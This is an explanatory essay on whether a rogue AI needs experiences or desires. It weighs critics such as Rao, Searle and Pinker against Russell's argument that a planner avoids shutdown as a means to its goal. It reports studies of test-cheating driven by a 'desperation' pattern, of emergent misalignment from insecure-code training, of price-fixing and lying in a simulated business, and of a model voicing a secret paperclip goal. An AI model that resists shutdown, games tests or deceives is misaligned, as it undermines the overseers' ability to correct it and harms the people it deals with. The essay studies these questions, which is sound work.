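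## Does a rogue AI need desires or experiences like ours?

A rogue AI is a system that pursues aims, and a critic can deny that machines have aims while accepting everything that evaluators such as METR measure about a model's behavior. Pinker argues that people who fear AI are projecting human drives onto it. The philosopher John Searle argues that a computer can't be malicious because it has no real motives. Rao takes the objection furthest, arguing that fear of rogue AI makes no sense unless the machine has experiences.

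### Rao's argument

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Presumably it is like something, for the bat, to find a moth by its echo, whereas it isn't like anything to be a brick. Rao's argument builds on this idea:

1. Words such as "intelligence" and "intention" have a definite sense only when they describe a being that has experiences.
2. Such a being experiences a world. It can tell itself apart from everything else, and its experiences fit together because a real world causes them. The most promising way for a machine to get this is to have a body and a place in the world.
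3. A model trained on text and pictures from the internet has neither, and its data don't add up to a world.
4. So talk of a superintelligent, wilful version of such a model is empty.

Rao compares a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

Rao leaves open whether machines can have experiences. Suppose someone replaced a salamander's neurons one at a time with circuits that did the same job, until its whole brain was silicon. Rao sees no good reason why its experience would have to disappear along the way, or why it couldn't. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, because it had at least an experience of time as it improved from game to game.

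Rao complains that people who fear AI skip this question. They see a number rise, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, and treat it as the growth of a mind. By that standard, he says, a printed bus schedule "thinks 1000 moves ahead" and is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it.

### A chess program that "wants" to keep its queen

The first step of Rao's argument needs qualifying because he accepts that a thermostat has intentions in a harmless sense, and objects only when people stretch the word to cover powerful machines. A chess program is a good test because it is far more complicated than a thermostat and almost certainly feels nothing.

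A chess program might count 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn and 1,000 for checkmate. It looks several moves ahead and chooses the moves that lead to the best total. If you attack its queen with a bishop, it will move the queen, capture the bishop or put another piece in the way. Anyone who knows that the program "wants" to keep its queen can predict this in thousands of positions that nobody has seen before. Trying to work out the next move from a complete wiring diagram of the computer would be hopeless.

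We can predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his account, if this reliably predicts what the system does, there is no further fact about whether it "really" has a goal.

That doesn't commit us to saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because gravity predicts the fall just as well without the "desire". Rao's bus schedule fails for a different reason, which is that it doesn't adjust to changes. If workmen close a road, the schedule still lists the old times, while a chess program that meets an unexpected move finds another way to reach its goal.

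A claim about a goal can also be wrong, which suggests that it means something. If the program can force checkmate by giving up its queen, it does so at once, because it gains 1,000 points and loses only 9. We can therefore predict its play better by assuming that it wants to win than by assuming that it wants to keep its queen, which is usually a means to winning.

John Searle argued that a computer can't set out to destroy us because it has no beliefs, desires or motives. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He applied this to rogue AI in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*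 (2015) quotes the main passages. Searle said that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of anything. He also argued that we should worry about a malicious machine only if its malice is real, which would require consciousness.

Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants Searle's view of consciousness but argues that it doesn't rule out a robot uprising. Searle accepts that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The duplicate must then contain something that functions as a desire, which Häggström calls a "z-desire", with "z" for "zombie". Chess programs adjust how they score positions by playing against themselves, and one might come to give higher scores to positions with both rooks on the c-file, though no programmer asked for that. Even if this preference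 is only a z-desire, the program still moves its rooks there. A z-desire to wipe out humanity would likewise be as effective as a real desire.

Häggström's reply succeeds. Malice matters when we decide whom to blame, but people have always had good reason to fear floods and diseases, which have no malice.

The chess program shows that "goal" can have a definite sense without experience, but not that any machine has broad and stable goals about the world. Like AlphaGo, it can't consider whether someone is about to switch it off. Its programmers also wrote down what counts as winning, whereas nobody writes down a language model's aims. Researchers have to infer them from its behaviour, and a pattern that holds in their tests may not hold elsewhere. Chess also has fixed rules, so practice games are exactly like real ones. Rao makes a similar point about Go, where a model of the game can match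 the game exactly.

### Does it need a body?

Rao thinks one version of the fear could be coherent, though he considers the scenario about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. Engineers would train an AI on a huge supply of organised sensory data, perhaps in a robot body, and increase its powers until it became hostile or indifferent to us.

Byrnes, who expects researchers to find a simple core of intelligence, replied that if a powerful AI needs a robot body, people can build robots. He named three claims that he rejected and asked which one Rao believed: that nobody would ever make such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to.

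Rao's answer was closest to the last of these. He said that controlling such a machine would be ordinary engineering, at most like "aligning" with sharks or the Covid virus. He also said that a machine with a hundred times our computing power would not be a hundred times as good at getting things done, because the world is too difficult. He suggested that we may already be close to the limit, which could be partly why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

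This may be true, but it is a different kind of argument from the one Rao began with. He first called the fear nonsense, like the fear of ghosts, and ended with a forecast about how much extra computing power can achieve. That forecast needs evidence, but it rests on a guess about evolution. His comparison with the Covid virus is also awkward for him, because the virus killed millions of people and nobody thinks viruses have experiences.

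Rao's claim about training data has become less plausible since he made it. Citing GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, he described the internet as a junk heap of recorded sensations and text that isn't about anything. But the people who wrote the text had bodies and were mostly writing about the world. A million recipes contain a lot of information about food, even for a reader that can't taste it. Systems built on models trained on such text now do a good deal of skilled work. Either their data were enough like a world, or a system can act competently without experiencing one. Rao's argument fails in both cases, at least as an argument about danger.

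Defenders of the fear also say that Rao is attacking something they don't believe. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo each published a detailed scenario in which training produces a dangerous AI, and neither relies on consciousness. In Ngo's, a network has a goal if it has learned to represent outcomes that correlated with high reward across many tasks. The network later learns enough about its own situation to pursue those outcomes in ways its makers wouldn't approve of. MIRI points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves out experience.

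A weak popular version of an argument doesn't make the careful version meaningless. Rao could fairly reply that popular writing about AI is less careful, and he says his essay is mainly about informal talk. In 2022 there was also little evidence to cite except thought experiments and odd behaviour in small test environments.

The remaining disagreement is over whether rogue AI is an ordinary engineering risk. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. MIRI uses the case to show that software can do great harm without malice. Rao would agree, since he lists ruinous trading algorithms among the ordinary risks. But the Knight Capital software did nothing to stop people from turning it off. A system that acted to prevent its own shutdown would be a new kind of engineering problem, and describing what makes it new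 doesn't require mentioning experience.

### Staying switched on as a means

A machine could resist being turned off without fearing death, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes. Russell's main concern is a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that leaves out something we care about.

Suppose a factory produces 100 tonnes a day with its smoke filter off and 99 tonnes with it on. A program that maximises tonnes will turn the filter off. It needs no ill will towards the neighbours. Their health isn't part of its objective, so it will damage their lungs for a gain of 1 per cent. Russell argues more generally that when an objective depends on only some of the things a system controls, the system will often set the rest to extreme values.

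Like Carlsmith, he expects capable systems to seek resources and continued operation as means to their tasks. Suppose a planning program gets one point for each order it fills over ten days, and it can fill 100 a day. Its operators intend to shut it down after the fourth day, which would leave it with 400 points. If it could avoid the shutdown by giving up one day's work, it would finish with 900. A planner that compares only the totals will avoid the shutdown, and it would do the same if the points were for translated pages or paperclips.

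Russell's argument doesn't apply to every goal. A program whose score covers only today's orders gains nothing from running tomorrow. If obeying a shutdown request is worth more than 500 points, the planner will obey. The argument therefore requires a system that has strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, plans fairly far ahead, and has an objective that gives too little weight to accepting correction. Engineers can investigate all three without knowing whether the system feels anything.

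### Apes, elephants and genies

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker accuses AI pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because our intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is competitive. Since "being smart is not the same as wanting something", he thinks a machine that didn't evolve needn't have those goals.

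Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* points out that female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. If we had evolved from animals like them, it argues, we might not associate intelligence with dominance. Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence*, in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, also accuses believers in AGI of anthropomorphism.

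The charge is fair against films in which a computer becomes proud and vengeful once it becomes intelligent, but it doesn't affect Russell's argument. Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is nearly the same as the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear rogue AI also accept. The planner with the 900 points has no drive to dominate anyone, but it still gains by staying in control. MIRI compares such a system to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, by being better at getting food and space.

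Pinker calls this version self-refuting. He says it assumes that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. It also assumes that the machine is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. In his view, weighing conflicting goals sensibly is part of being intelligent, not a separate feature that engineers could forget to install.

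Pinker's argument works well against stories about genies who take wishes literally, since current language models usually understand what a request means. But a system, like a swindler, can understand what people want without trying to give it to them. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods also suggest that testing is less reliable than Pinker's argument requires.

Pinker adds that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Companies now provide much of that cooperation whenever they put a model in a harness, the software that lets it use tools.

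### Human-like conduct learned from text

Today's models often behave like people, which complicates critics' warnings against treating machines as human. Although the models didn't evolve as humans did, they learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots from films. To predict the next line of a novel or an online argument, the model has to represent what the characters or speakers believe and want. Later training selects and refines one persona, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. Marks and colleagues think one can predict much of what an AI assistant does by asking what such a character would do. They don't claim that the idea is original or that it explains everything.

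The evidence in Anthropic's *The persona selection model* includes examples of Claude models talking as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The paper grants that Anthropic's training encourages a warm, conversational manner, but nobody would train a model to claim that it wears clothes.

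More worrying evidence comes from experiments published in 2025, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. On the persona account, the training made the Assistant more like a character who would secretly sabotage a customer's program, and such a character probably has other vices. The account also predicts that the effect will disappear if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, since supplying it is then merely helpful, and researchers found that it does.

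These character traits form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that strengthen a trait when added to a model's activity. In the model OLMo-3, vectors for all four traits studied were present within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and they could still largely strengthen those traits after the model had become an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may have values nobody intended.

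So Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, but a model could pick up an imitation of one from us. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. If so, some anthropomorphism helps predict what these systems will do. That would also help safety researchers, because familiar faults are easier to look for than alien ones.

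### Desperation in a coding agent

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it seems to react emotionally. They found internal patterns that correspond to particular emotion concepts, including one active when the model processes text about desperate people.

One of their experiments examined cheating on programming tasks. A model that keeps failing a software test may write the expected values into its program, so that the test passes although the program doesn't work. The desperation pattern grew stronger in the steps just before the model did this. To test whether the pattern helped cause the cheating, the researchers varied its strength. Strengthening it raised the rate of cheating from 5 to 70 per cent, and suppressing it brought the rate close to zero.

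In the experiment, a pattern that is also active when the model reads about people in desperate situations makes cheating much more likely. This doesn't show that the model feels desperate, and the result can be described without attributing desperation to it. But a programmer who had never heard of desperation would have had little reason to look for the pattern. Anthropic concludes that it may sometimes be advisable to reason about models as if they had emotions, even if they don't feel them as people do.

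### Is it only role-play?

A sceptic can say that a model that behaves badly is only playing a part, and in one case this is almost certainly true. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged that goal. But the model had already been trained on writing about rogue AI, where paperclips are the standard example.

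A model can play a villain harmlessly in conversation, but if it has tools, its actions can do harm. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. If it did the same in a real market, customers would pay higher prices even if it were only playing a ruthless businessman.

Role-play matters for judging how often a model will behave badly. If a test reads like a thriller, a model may act as a character in a thriller would, and then behave quite differently in routine office work, so a high rate of bad behaviour in a dramatic test is weak evidence about everyday use. Role-play also matters for preventing bad behaviour. In 2026, Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved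 AI made it behave better.

A deeper dispute is whether anything lies behind the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day openly pursue its own aims. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own. In between, the model might contain another human-like character playing the Assistant, or a simple mechanism that switches between characters for a purpose such as keeping users engaged.

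The evidence is mixed. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file, much as a pretrained model does. The output showed no sign of a hidden agent pursuing its own plans.

Another experiment is harder to explain. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five that the model avoids and swapping which one went with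 heads. In much of the set, the model favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the original pretrained model usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. That counts against the purest form of the operating-system view, though it falls well short of showing that the model is an alien with plans. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question. They also expect that much larger amounts of later training could make models less like characters in their training text, although they hadn't noticed this in 2025.

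### Removing the mental terms

One way to separate projection from real danger is to restate each fear as a claim about behaviour and see what is left.

| The fear in mental terms | The same fear as behaviour | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| It hates us | It harms people even when this does nothing for its task | Mostly projection, though a model might imitate hatred |
| It wants to rule us | It takes control of people even when this does nothing for its task | Mostly projection, with the same exception |
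| It wants to live | Across many tasks, it chooses plans that keep it running | A definite danger in systems that plan ahead and can represent a shutdown |
| It doesn't care about us | Its choices stay the same when the harm to people increases | A definite danger |
| It deceives us | It gives false reports when these lead to results that its training rewarded | A definite danger |
| It wakes up | Nothing in particular | Projection |

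"Definite" here means that researchers could check for the behaviour, not that it is likely. Some of it has already appeared on a small scale, as when Claude lied to its simulated business partners. But a system that lies to get a better price is very different from one that nobody can stop, and we can't tell from the table how likely the second is.

Rao, Searle and Pinker are right about the rows on hatred, ambition and awakening, but the other fears don't require the machine to experience anything. MIRI points out that hikers can predict what a bear will do, and take precautions, without knowing whether it is conscious. They would need to know whether it is conscious to decide how they ought to treat it, and people would need to know the same about a machine they were about to switch off.
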